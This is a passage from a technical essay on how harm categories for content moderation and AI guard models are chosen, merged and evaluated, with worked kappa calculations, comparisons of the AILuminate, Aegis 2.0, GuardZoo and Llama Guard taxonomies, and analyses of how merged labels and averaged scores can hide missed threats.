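They agree on 934 posts, so po is 0.934. The agreement expected by chance is 0.905² + 0.078² + 0.017², or about 0.825. This gives:

kappa = (0.934 − 0.825) / (1 − 0.825) ≈ 0.62

By Schouten's condition, a merger raises kappa if its ratio is above 1 − 0.62, or 0.38:

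| Labels merged | Posts on which the annotators split | Splits expected by chance | Ratio | Kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult and threat | 16 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 0.71 |
| Normal and threat | 10 | 30.8 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Normal and insult | 40 | 141.2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Merging insults and threats raises kappa from 0.62 to 0.71. The annotators split between insult and threat on only 16 posts, compared with 40 for normal and insult. But normal and insult are both more common than threat, so chance alone would produce many more splits between them.

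Two rare labels meet the condition easily because the denominator is the product of two small numbers. With these totals and this overall agreement, merging insult and threat would raise kappa with only two split posts out of 1,000, while merging normal and insult would require 54. If both annotators used each of two labels for only 1% of posts, chance would produce an expected 0.2 split posts per 1,000, so a single observed one would give a ratio of five.

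The merger raises kappa but leaves the annotators' disagreement about threats unchanged. Kappa for threats alone, with the other two labels combined, is only 0.22. At least one annotator saw a threat in 30 posts, and they agreed on four. For ten of the others, one annotator chose threat and the other chose normal.

The formula does not measure severity, so the numbers and the recommended merger would be the same if the labels were "joke" and "compliment" instead of "insult" and "threat".

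A different measure of agreement can recommend a different merger. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S assumes that chance gives every label an equal share. For n labels, the formula is:

S = (n × po − 1) / (n − 1)

*The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (Warrens, 2012) proved that at least one merger always raises S too, if the annotators disagree at all. In the invented table, S starts at 0.901. Merging insults with threats lowers it to 0.900, but merging insults with normal posts raises it to 0.948 because that removes the most disagreements, so a team that tried to maximise S would label insults as harmless.

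### How an overall score hides a rare label

In the invented table, the overall kappa of 0.62 gave little sign of the poor agreement on threats. Warrens (2011) shows in *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average* that overall kappa averages the separate kappas for each category, weighting each by 1 − pe, calculated for that category against all the others combined. A rare category therefore gets little weight. For threats, the weight is 0.033 out of a total of 0.349, or about 10%.

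A rare category can still be reliable. Warrens uses a table of 2,574 people's religion at age 16 and in 2004. About 2.5% were Jewish, and their category had the highest kappa of the four, 0.86, but only 4% of the weight in the overall kappa of 0.67. He recommends publishing each category's kappa alongside the overall one. For a harm taxonomy, this would at least show which labels annotators use inconsistently, although a kappa based on a handful of examples would be very uncertain.

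Some measures let researchers weight one kind of mistake more heavily than another. Warrens (2014), in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, discusses a version of kappa by Bloch and Kraemer for medical tests, where a missed disease can delay treatment and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. Before calculating it, researchers must choose a weight between 0 and 1 for misses relative to false alarms.

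Suppose an expert marks 20 of 1,000 posts as threats and a crowd worker marks five, four of which the expert also marked. Ordinary kappa, which weights both kinds of mistake equally, is 0.31. If only misses count, kappa falls to 0.20, because the worker missed 16 of the expert's 20 threats. If only false alarms count, it rises to 0.80, because only one of the worker's five flags was wrong. Someone has to choose the weight by judging how bad a missed threat is.

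The weight the researchers chose for misses makes no difference if they publish only an overall score. Warrens shows that a weighted average of these figures across all categories equals ordinary kappa, whatever that weight is.

### The case for merging

A label that annotators can't apply consistently gives a classifier contradictory examples, and better training may not solve this. Muhumuza and colleagues tried training on the full split of votes, and also tried a model with a separate output for each annotator. Neither method recovered accuracy on posts where annotators had split between hateful and offensive, and the researchers concluded that the labels for these posts had never been reliable. They criticize majority voting, but their result also supports merging, because a model loses very little when a distinction that no model can learn from the labels is removed from them.

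Some distinctions are also little more than a choice of words. The 2018 team got similar results with all three names for the merged category, which suggests that workers responded to the names in much the same way, at least when only one of them was on the list.

One of Guberman and Hemphill's two statements about violence covered threats made to protect the writer's own rights, and the other covered all other violent threats. No threat could fit both, but workers ticked both statements for each of the two threatening tweets. The researchers suggest that tweets, then limited to 140 characters, may be too short to show the motive. Merging the statements into "threatens violence" would still record the harm and would lose only a distinction that workers couldn't make.

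The case for merging is weaker where annotators disagree about a difference that matters, as with the "hateful" label from the 2018 list. *To Target or Not to Target* (2020) reports that, in the study's data, an average of only 2.95 out of five workers agreed on the label for hateful tweets, compared with 3.47 for spam, 3.53 for abusive tweets and 3.90 for normal ones.

The same paper compares similarly worded tweets with different labels. A tweet swearing about being done with Twitter was labelled Hateful, while one swearing about just being done was labelled Abusive. Neither tweet attacks a group, so the difference looks like noise. In another pair, a tweet calling "some women" pathetic was labelled Hateful, while one calling "some people" pathetic was labelled Abusive. These labels follow the definition of hate speech, which requires an attack on a group. Low agreement on a label can therefore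 reflect both mistakes and a real distinction.

Founta and colleagues kept the Hateful label partly because its definition clearly describes the groups that hate speech targets. This was a good argument based on the label's meaning. They could have made a similar argument for threats, which have their own recognisable meaning, but they judged the Cyberbullying label mainly by its vote count.

### From threats to "harassment or not"

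Golbeck and colleagues shortened their list even further in *A Large Labeled Corpus for Online Harassment Research* (2017). They selected tweets using ten keywords and phrases linked to racism, Islamophobia, homophobia, antisemitism and sexism. Their coders began with several labels, including threats, hate speech, direct harassment and potentially offensive content. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber report in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) that the team reduced these to two labels, harassment and non-harassment, after an initial round.

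Golbeck and colleagues wanted to separate serious harassment from content that was only potentially offensive, so they drew the line by severity, unlike in the 2018 merger. A threat that a coder recognised would still count as harassment even if it contained no swear words, whereas in the 2018 study a calm threat could end up labelled Normal.

But the shorter list no longer separates threats from insults. A moderator who wants to send threats to an emergency team and insults to the usual queue would need the coders' original labels, if these survive, or would have to reread every tweet marked as harassment. The public version has 20,360 tweets because the team removed many duplicates from the 35,000 they had described.

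### Keeping a rare or confusing label

Researchers can also keep an unreliable label and publish its weaknesses. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), a collection of annotated Punjabi songs, has a label for casteism, or hostility based on caste. Four annotators labelled the same 158 song segments. For each kind of harm, the paper reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators. It was 0.84 for profanity and 0.64 for violence. Casteism had so few examples that a single changed judgment could strongly affect its score. The researchers kept the label and treated the shortage as a reason to collect more examples.

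*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) has a similar problem with scams. Annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but kappa was lower than for adult content because scams were rarer and harder to label consistently. The researchers checked whether this affected their comparison of removal rates for hateful tweets and scams by repeating the analysis with different definitions of a scam, from tweets that one annotator had flagged to tweets that all three had.

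They also labelled violent hate in a separate step. Annotators first sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, then labelled the hateful ones violent or non-violent. This way, two annotators can disagree about whether a tweet is violent while still agreeing that it is hateful. The 2018 study could have made threats a similar second label under Abusive, provided its definition of Abusive was wide enough to include calm threats.

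Recent work on guard models combines merging with ways to limit the damage. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) pooled examples from nine safety datasets and matched equivalent categories to get a list of 19. It then cut the list to 15 by merging categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

Frequent overlap between two categories is a reason to examine them, but it isn't enough to justify merging them, because one conversation can involve several harms. In the new dataset, 35% of the unsafe examples belong to more than one category.

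Mo and colleagues then relabelled all 32,460 examples using the shorter list. Three language models labelled every example, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. Relabelling is safer than converting old labels automatically, because an example whose old category has disappeared gets a new judgment instead of being marked safe by default.

They also grouped related categories without merging them. Their system sends each conversation to one or more specialised models. A single model can handle closely related categories, such as animal abuse and child abuse, and still output the exact category. Developers can therefore train a model on related harms together and keep a separate label for each.

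Labels can also be merged because they mean the same thing. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) combines existing datasets, one of which listed "derogation" and "dehumanization" under both attacks on identity and attacks on affiliation. The researchers merged these duplicates. They also excluded labels that didn't match their definition of abusive language. A critic can challenge that definition more directly than a cut based on low vote counts.

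Before merging labels, a team can use the confusion between them to find problems in their definitions. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, lists the pairs of risk categories that annotators mixed up most often. In one example, a bored student asks to talk about something else. The benchmark classed this as a motivational risk, but an annotator thought behavioural risk fitted better. A note on where off-topic requests belong might settle such cases without merging the two categories.

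## How AI safety datasets choose their categories now

Founta and colleagues took seven labels from earlier research and used workers' votes to shorten the list. Teams that build AI safety datasets today also borrow from earlier lists, but they seldom let annotators remove categories. A developer or a committee writes the categories, and annotators apply them. A category such as help with chemical weapons can therefore stay on a list even if hardly anyone asks a chatbot for that help. Researchers still merge categories when they combine datasets whose lists don't match.

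### A committee writes the list

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, founded a working group on AI safety at the end of 2023. Its weekly meetings typically drew more than 100 people. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a few attendees wrote a harm taxonomy over ten weeks, with comments from the meetings. They interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, more than 50 safety datasets, a similar number of research and policy papers, and over ten sets of community guidelines from industry. Finally, they refined the definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts.

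The organisations they thank for feedback include the Antisemitism Policy Trust, the Human Trafficking Foundation and Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse. People who work on such harms know about cases that a random sample of chats might miss.

The group gave priority to categories that met at least one of these criteria:

- Countries widely recognise the activity as illegal.
- The harm poses a heightened risk to society, as help with indiscriminate weapons does.
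- The harm poses a heightened risk to individuals, as the release of someone's private information does.

None of these criteria concerns how often a harm occurs or how well annotators agree about it. The group used them to choose 13 categories, and version 0.5 had tests for seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The group left tests for specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content for later.

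The MLCommons group chose its categories first, then produced 43,090 test prompts from templates. Child sexual exploitation got its own test set because the group had decided to test for it. The 2018 Twitter study started with the tweets and kept a label only if it received enough votes on them.

A committee can still leave out a harm. Under violent crimes, the taxonomy lists mass violence, murder, physical assault, violent domestic abuse and terror. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help word the message "We know what time you leave the house". No subcategory under the three crime headings lists threats or stalking, and the notes on violent crimes exclude purely psychological harm. The definitions aren't meant to be exhaustive, so one evaluator could decide that the chatbot had encouraged violence, but another could reasonably let the answer pass. The criterion about risk to individuals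 would have justified a category for threats.

The group wrote rules for cases that fit more than one category. A violent sexual crime goes under sex-related crimes, or under child sexual exploitation if the victim is under 18. Workers in the 2018 study had no such rules for choosing between Offensive and Abusive.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0, which has 12 categories and tests for all of them. Elections no longer have their own category and now fall under specialised advice, along with financial, health and legal matters. A committee can therefore merge categories too. Version 0.5 had named election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society, but a developer can't tell from a grade for specialised advice whether a chatbot failed on elections or on tax. The working group settled such design questions by consensus. Anyone could join,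 though most members were researchers and engineers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses version 1.4 of the standard, which still has 12 categories.

MLCommons grades each tested system on every category as well as overall, so a poor result on child sexual exploitation remains visible even if the system does well elsewhere. But its benchmark covers only one prompt and one response at a time. MLCommons therefore excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, and gives bias as an example.

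Annotators have a smaller role in this process than they did in 2018. A group of fine-tuned models classifies each response as violating the standard or not, and people check a small share of the labels. Those people can disagree about a response without putting the category at risk of being lost.

For some harms, MLCommons looked for annotators with specialist knowledge. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that an average annotator may miss some unacceptable responses about suicide and self-harm. MLCommons therefore hired a company with expertise in clinical psychiatry, which developed levels of suicidal intent for users' prompts. Annotators can then consider the user's condition when they judge the response. MLCommons planned to include these judgments in a later release.

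It took a similar approach for Hindi, because its main suppliers relied on machine translation and had only a lay understanding of Indian culture. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, worked with social workers, journalists, psychologists and researchers to write 1,000 prompts about hate and another 1,000 about sex-related crimes. The categories stayed the same, but local experts decided what typical examples looked like.

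### Annotators with an "Other" box

Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, gave annotators a way to add to the list. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, began with categories that overlapped with the taxonomies of OpenAI, Google, Meta and MLCommons. (Shaona Ghosh led both this paper and the one on AILuminate.) Their 12 core categories were:

- hate
- harassment
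- threats
- violence
- profanity
- sexual content
- sexual content involving minors
- suicide and self-harm
- guns and illegal weapons
- controlled substances
- privacy
- criminal planning and confessions

The team separated sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, and harassment from hate, because it expected customers to want to moderate them separately. It included confessions because people might tell a chatbot about crimes they had committed. The team drew these reasons from how a guard model might be used, and could not have found them by counting votes.

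The researchers took prompts from four existing collections, including attempts to get around chatbots' safety training. They generated most of the responses with an older model that complied with many harmful requests. Twelve annotators living in the United States then labelled the conversations. Eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering. Each conversation got at least three sets of labels, and annotators could assign several categories.

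If a conversation was harmful but fitted no category, they chose "Other". They then picked from a list of further possible harms or described the harm in their own words, and explained their choice. The researchers later sorted these answers into nine more categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorised advice
- politics, misinformation and conspiracy theories
- fraud and deception
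- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- high-risk government decisions
- malware
- manipulation

Aegis 2.0 kept all nine categories that came from its free-text box, though each had few examples. Training the guard model with the longer list slightly improved its average score on separating harmful content from harmless. This shows that a free-text box can add useful categories, at least with trained annotators, which the 2018 study had left open.

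The annotators probably didn't discover all nine harms themselves, because the researchers had offered suggestions and the instructions linked to examples of what "Other" might contain. MLCommons v0.5, one of the taxonomies the team had consulted, already covered specialised advice, elections and intellectual property. The annotators could also report only the harms they recognised in the four prompt collections.

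Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% agreement between annotators overall, but agreement about threats could be much weaker. Team leads checked 10% to 15% of each batch and sent back corrections.

The team counted votes for all harm categories together when deciding whether a conversation was unsafe, which avoided the split votes of 2018. But a real threat was still wrongly labelled safe if one annotator chose Threat and two chose Safe.

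Annotators could also choose "Needs Caution" when they lacked the context to judge. "We know what time you leave the house" is a good candidate for this label, since a friend planning a surprise party might write it. The researchers converted every Needs Caution label to Safe before training their guard models. This changed the label of 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled conversations, or 13%. Counting them as unsafe instead would have raised the unsafe share from 52% to 65%.

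The team made this choice to get a guard that wouldn't block too much, and left a stricter version for later work. Another developer can convert the labels the other way, since a company selling to businesses might reject dark jokes that a gaming company would accept. But a developer who uses the team's guard instead of its data also gets the permissive choice.

The instructions may also have made some categories look rarer than they were. Annotators had to choose as few categories as they could and avoid overlaps where possible. They might therefore label a message threatening a former girlfriend only as harassment.

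Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few examples of "Sexual (minor)" and "Threat", and said they were collecting more. Cyberbullying was dropped from the 2018 list because of its low count, whereas the NVIDIA team treated its own low counts as a shortage of data. Its guard model may still be weak on threats, but the team can measure that weakness because it has a label for them.

The chatbots' responses needed separate labels, because a conversation can contain a harmful request and a safe refusal. If annotators had labelled the conversation unsafe, three language models classified the response. If at least two classified it as unsafe, the researchers gave it that label and kept every harm category that any of the three had assigned. A rare category could therefore be kept even if only one model had assigned it.

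The team chose these models and their instructions by checking which combination agreed best with WildGuard, an existing guard model. The team's own analysis had found that WildGuard's dataset contained too little about child sexual abuse and suicide, so this method could favour models that miss the same cases as WildGuard.

### Nine datasets with one list

Mo and colleagues pooled nine datasets to build GuardZoo in 2026. The datasets were hard to combine because they used different names for similar harms, and some had no harm categories, only safe and unsafe labels. The largest source, Aegis 2.0, supplied 9,219 conversations.

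The researchers first combined equivalent categories, such as "violence and physical harm" from WildGuardMix and "violence, aiding and abetting" from BeaverTails. They then merged categories that often occurred together, so patterns in the labels guided these mergers, as in 2018.

Aegis 2.0 had a category for threats, but none of GuardZoo's 15 categories has that name. A threat could now fall under "Physical Harm, Weapons, & Drugs" or "Hate Speech, Discrimination, & Harassment". The Aegis examples may still be in the data, but a developer who wants to find the threats among them has to go back to the original labels.

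The team relabelled the conversations using Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. It accepted a label only if all three models gave the same verdict and categories, which settled 62% of the conversations. People labelled the rest, using written definitions and examples from the original datasets.

These people belonged to a team of 20 to 30 long-term annotators at a data company. They came from several regions and had passed a qualifying exam. The researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves, and random samples of new labels were checked every day.

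A conversation therefore went to a person if even one model disagreed with the others. Suppose each model has a 40% chance of recognising a calm threat, and the models err independently. A majority vote among the three would miss 65% of such threats. GuardZoo's procedure labels a threat "safe" without a human check only if all three models miss it, which would happen 22% of the time (0.6³). The true figure is probably higher because models often make the same mistakes, and the human annotators could miss some of the threats they check. Still, the procedure uses disagreement to find difficult cases, whereas the 2018 vote discarded it.

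The team also allowed several categories per conversation. Annotators labelled one story, in which a hypnotist makes a teenage girl perform suggestive acts in an adults-only show, as child abuse, sexually explicit content and non-violent unethical behaviour. If they had been limited to one label, they might have chosen only sexually explicit content, and the dataset would not have recorded the danger to a child.

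Some categories remain very small. Only 70 conversations have child abuse as their sole category, compared with 2,259 for hate speech, discrimination and harassment. Other child abuse conversations, like the hypnotist story, are among the 5,776 with more than one category.

One category may have got lost after the labelling. The researchers' guard system, RouteGuard, has five specialised models and a router that selects which of them should examine a conversation. The paper's appendix divides the categories among the five models but assigns only 14 of the 15, leaving out "Terrorism & Organized Crime".

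During training, the router learns to select the models whose categories a conversation violates. If no model covers terrorism, the router is trained to select none for a conversation labelled only as terrorism, just as it is for a safe conversation. GuardZoo contains 154 of these terrorism-only conversations, and each one in the training data would have taught the router to treat terrorism as safe.

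The gap may be an error in the appendix, in which case the system lost nothing. But it illustrates how a category can remain through collection, annotation and merging, then disappear when someone regroups the list for training. A team can guard against this by checking, after every change, that each old category maps to a category in the new list.

### How a model's first guess led to single labels

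*PL-Guard*, the Polish benchmark, took its 14 categories from Meta's Llama Guard. It generated harmful questions for these categories, collected answers from several chatbots, and had Llama Guard label more than 7,000 questions and answers. Three annotators then reviewed the labels.

Llama Guard can assign several categories to one text, but it assigned only one in 99% of cases, so the researchers told annotators to choose the single most fitting category. That figure describes the model's behaviour, and people might have seen more than one harm in the same text. In GuardZoo, 35% of unsafe conversations have several categories. The two datasets differ, and a question written to illustrate one category will often contain only one harm, so the 99% figure may be nearly right for the Polish dataset. The researchers could have tested this by letting people assign several categories to a sample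 before they saw the model's labels.

All three annotators labelled the first 100 texts and agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92. Like kappa, this measure corrects for chance agreement. After that, one person reviewed each text. With so few texts in the test, some of the 14 harm categories can have had only a few examples. The annotators were also correcting the same suggested labels, which may have made them agree more than if they had labelled the texts from scratch.

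To get more training data, the team matched WildGuardMix's categories by hand to Llama Guard's. Four of Llama Guard's categories had no equivalent: non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. The team used only about 8,000 examples that fitted well. It was right not to force the rest into unsuitable categories, but the added data made those four categories a smaller share of the combined dataset.

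They later added over 100,000 examples from PolyGuard, which already used Llama Guard's categories, and kept only the top-ranked category for each. If PolyGuard listed a text under both hate and violent crimes, the Polish training data recorded only one. For the test set, they chose 50 examples of each harm and 200 safe texts. A guard that misses child sexual exploitation therefore loses as many points as one that misses hate, however rare the category is in real use.

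### How developers' lists compare

Llama Guard's 14 categories, as listed in *PL-Guard*, closely follow the work of MLCommons. Thirteen cover the same subjects as the 13 categories of v0.5, including a separate one for elections. Meta added a category for code interpreter abuse, meaning attempts to misuse a chatbot's ability to run programs. Meta employees had taken part in the MLCommons working group, as had people from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Intel.

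The lists below differ in length and in their treatment of two severe harms:

| Harm taxonomy | Who wrote it | Harm categories | Child sexual abuse | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | MLCommons working group | 12 | Own category | No category |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 14 | Own category | No category |
| Aegis 2.0 | NVIDIA, with additions from annotators' answers | 12 core, 9 added | Own category | Own category |
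| OpenAI's moderation dataset (2022) | OpenAI | 8 | Own category | Hateful threats only |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 4 | No category | No category |
| GuardZoo | University and industry researchers | 15 | Part of child abuse | No category |

A harm without its own category may still fall under a broader one. ShieldGemma, for instance, has separate policies on sexually explicit content and harassment. Anthropic's biology classifier isn't in the table because it covers a single field, for which the company wrote its own detailed rules.

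The lists are not fully independent. NVIDIA borrowed from OpenAI, Google, Meta and MLCommons, and GuardZoo took more than a quarter of its conversations from NVIDIA. The MLCommons group found that its v0.5 taxonomy had similar categories to 17 others, but it had reviewed more than 25 taxonomies before finishing its own. Agreement between the lists is therefore weak evidence that they cover every important harm. If the early lists leave out threats, later ones can easily do the same.

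Cruz Filho and colleagues derived their categories from AILuminate's because verdicts based on a home-made taxonomy can't be compared with those of other systems. To test their classifier against AILuminate, they convert each category back into the hazards it came from, which they acknowledge loses information. Their category C3 is converted into sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content, so a correct flag on ordinary pornography also becomes a flag for child sexual exploitation.

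They also left out elections because they considered that part of the standard unstable. A committee's decision about where to put a harm can therefore lead other developers to drop it. They added leaks of confidential company information, which no public standard covered, but found no public examples to train on, so they placed the leaks in the category for private information. The definitions now cover these leaks, but the classifier has had little chance to learn to detect them.

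### Policies that a guard reads at run time

A classifier with a fixed list of categories can't report a harm that its developers left out. Guard models that take a written policy as input with each text, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, avoid this limit. Cruz Filho and colleagues trace this design to Llama Guard, which receives a list of categories along with the text and names the ones violated. ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time, so an operator with 12 policies has to run it 12 times on each text.

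RouteGuard offers another way to add a harm category. Developers train a specialised model for the new harm and update the router, leaving the existing models unchanged. This requires labelled examples of the harm, while adding it to a written policy requires only a definition.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether their guard could apply categories that were missing from its training policy. They wrote definitions for financial, legal and medical advice, listing what a chatbot should not do and what it can do. Under legal advice, for example, it can explain how courts work but should not advise someone on their own case. They added a fourth category for sexual or otherwise unsuitable requests to image generators, then generated test examples for all four.

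They compared a guard trained only on safety data with one that had also learned from 1,080 "topic-following" dialogues. In these dialogues, written instructions limit what a chatbot may discuss, and the model has to decide whether each user message stays within the limits. The scores are F1 for recognising harmful messages:

| Category added at run time | Safety data only | With topic-following dialogues |
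|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Unsuitable image requests | 0.699 | 0.772 |

Practice in following written rules, including rules unrelated to safety, helped the guard in all four new categories. But the categories weren't entirely unfamiliar, because the training data already contained examples of unauthorised advice and sexual content. Language models also wrote the test messages to fit the definitions. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how the guard would handle a harm unlike anything in its training data.

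The same researchers found that detailed descriptions of the categories didn't consistently work better than a list of their names. They suspect the underlying language model has already learned what words such as "violence" mean. If so, a guard may apply the usual meaning of a name even when the policy defines it differently. An operator whose definition of "threat" includes calm messages with no violent words should test whether the guard applies it.

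A guard model that reads its policy at run time largely solves the problem of lost category names. An operator who needs to separate child abuse material from adult pornography can write two definitions, even if the training data had one label for both. An operator can also restore a category that the developers dropped. With such a guard, Founta and colleagues could have restored the threats category after their study without relabelling 80,000 tweets.

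A new definition is less effective when harmful messages were labelled harmless in the training data. If annotators marked calmly worded threats as normal, or a team relabelled uncertain cases as safe, the guard has learned that such messages are acceptable. The new definition may overcome this, but the operator can't count on it.

Missing examples remain a problem too. A guard might recognise a new harm from its definition alone, but the operator needs labelled examples to measure how many cases it misses, and for a rare harm someone still has to find or write them. Whether a committee or a single operator writes the policy, someone also has to think of the harm first.

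The unit of annotation sets another limit. An operator can write a clear policy against sending someone 50 hostile messages in a week, but a guard model that receives one message at a time can't apply it.

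## What merged categories do to a trained classifier

When a classifier with a fixed list of categories learns insults and threats under one label, it gives each message a single score for both, and its test results also combine them.

### A classifier that misses every threat

Suppose a test set contains 980 insults and 20 threats, all labelled "abusive", and a classifier catches every insult but misses every threat. It has caught 980 of the 1,000 abusive messages, so its recall is 98%, and a developer who sees only that number could reasonably release it. Separate labels would show a recall of 100% for insults and 0% for threats.

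A classifier trained on the merged label may still learn to catch both threats and insults, because many threats resemble insults, but its score on that label can't show whether it has.

Even with a separate label, 20 threats are a weak test. If the classifier catches all 20, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its recall on threats is above about 86%, because a classifier with 86% recall would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

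### Micro and macro averages

Developers who test several categories usually combine the results into one number. For each category, they count true positives (TP, harmful messages caught), false positives (FP, messages wrongly put in the category) and false negatives (FN, messages missed). The F1 score is then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A micro average adds up the counts for all categories before applying the formula. A macro average calculates F1 for each category and takes the plain mean. If the classifier in the example also marks 20 harmless messages as insults, the results are:

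| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 980 | 20 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Threats | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Micro average | 980 | 20 | 20 | 0.98 |
| Macro average | | | | 0.49 |

The macro average shows the problem because it gives threats and insults equal weight. But if the developer merges the two labels before testing, only one category remains, and both averages are 0.98.

A macro average can also hide a failure when there are more categories. Mo and colleagues trained a small specialised guard on five categories: physical harm, self-harm, mental health crises, animal abuse and child abuse. Its macro F1 was 78.6%. It would have the same average if it scored zero on child abuse and 98.3% on each of the other four categories. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it can't be ruled out from the average alone.

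Small categories also make macro averages unstable. *SalamahBench* measured how often the Arabic language model ALLaM 2 gave unsafe or controversial answers in 11 harm categories. For prompts in Moroccan Arabic, the macro average was 8.3%, slightly higher than for Modern Standard Arabic. The rate for intellectual property was 40.4%. Without that category, the Moroccan average drops to about 5.1%, which is lower than for Modern Standard Arabic. Readers can spot both problems if the developer publishes the score and number of examples for each category.

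### Recent guards, category by category

Published results show that guard models detect some harm categories much better than others. In *Poly-Guard*'s tests against Instagram's policies, their average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Across social media platforms, their average recall was 0.479, so they missed more than half of the harmful content.

Overall accuracy can hide even worse recall. In *SalamahBench*, a multilingual guard model called PolyGuard caught only 6.7% of the responses that people had judged unsafe. Its overall accuracy was 1.4 percentage points higher than that of a program that calls every response safe.

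Cruz Filho and colleagues report F1 for each of their seven categories. The table compares Llama Guard 3, which supplied their training labels, with DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that learned from those labels:

| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and weapons | 200 | 0.775 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.482 |
| Sexual content, including child abuse | 300 | 0.734 | 0.646 |
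| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.671 |
| Private information and intellectual property | 200 | 0.389 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.309 |
| Nonviolent crime | 100 | 0.384 | 0.323 |
| Macro average | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.500 |

Sexual content, which looks like one of the strongest categories, combines sexual crimes, child sexual exploitation and adult pornography. The counts imply about 100 test prompts for each. A classifier that missed all 100 prompts about child exploitation and made no other mistake would have an F1 of 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.80. That is higher than Llama Guard 3's actual score, so the table can't show whether either model recognises child exploitation.

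When the models misclassified a harmful prompt, they usually labelled it safe rather than putting it in the wrong harm category. On the full benchmark, Llama Guard 3 labelled 1,520 of 5,761 harmful prompts (26%) as safe, so confusion between two harm categories explains only a small part of its errors.

Scores for harmful advice were especially low on the full benchmark, with an F1 of about 0.20 and a recall of 14%. Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute this to their own taxonomy, which widened AILuminate's category of specialised advice to cover any harm delivered as advice. Models then tended either to treat such content as harmless advice or to classify it by the underlying act, as nonviolent crime. They recommend returning to the narrower definition and classifying advice on how to commit an act under the act itself.

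The team's main evidence that the category is too broad is that models with 4 million and 8 billion parameters failed in the same way. But the small models had learned from the large one's labels, so they may have copied its mistakes. The team also produced the test labels by converting other datasets' categories, without checking the result against human judgment. A faulty conversion would make every model look equally bad. The category probably is too broad, but this experiment doesn't rule out the other two explanations.

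A classifier can perform consistently across harm categories. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports strong F1 scores in every harm category of the WildGuardMix test set. Its guard model matched another model in nine categories, scored higher in three and scored slightly lower in two. The guard was also trained on WildGuardMix, so this test was easier than most real deployments.

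### When two harms need different thresholds

Merging matters most when an operator would respond differently to the two harms. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, cFN the cost of missing a harmful message and cFP the cost of a false alarm. Letting the message pass has an average cost of p × cFN. Flagging it has an average cost of (1 − p) × cFP. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

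p > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

If a missed insult is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for insults is 0.5. If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for threats is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. With a merged label, the operator has to use one threshold for both.

Take 1,000 messages that might be insults and 1,000 that might be threats, each with a 5% chance of being what it seems. The costs below use one false alarm as the unit:

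| Threshold | Cost for possible insults | Cost for possible threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for insults, 0.01 for threats | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 for both | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 for both | 950 | 950 | 1,900 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the operator misses 50 threats, each counted as a loss of 99. With a threshold of 0.01, the operator catches the threats but also flags 950 harmless messages that looked a little like insults. Separate thresholds avoid both problems.

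An operator could compromise by averaging the costs. In the test set of 980 insults and 20 threats, a missed message costs (980 × 1 + 20 × 99) / 1,000 on average, or 2.96. That gives a threshold of 1 / 3.96, or about 0.25, which is half the right value for insults and 25 times the right value for threats. Because insults are much more common, they largely determine how the system treats threats.

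Merging two labels loses nothing here if the harms they describe are equally serious and get the same response. A platform that hides every insult does not need separate thresholds for "derogation" and "dehumanization".

Cruz Filho and colleagues specify that child sexual abuse material should always receive maximum severity, but they put it in the same category as pornography, so an operator would need to add another check to follow that rule. *HaloGuard 1.0* instead uses narrow categories and assigns them to risk tiers, so that developers can choose a different balance of training examples for each family of harms.

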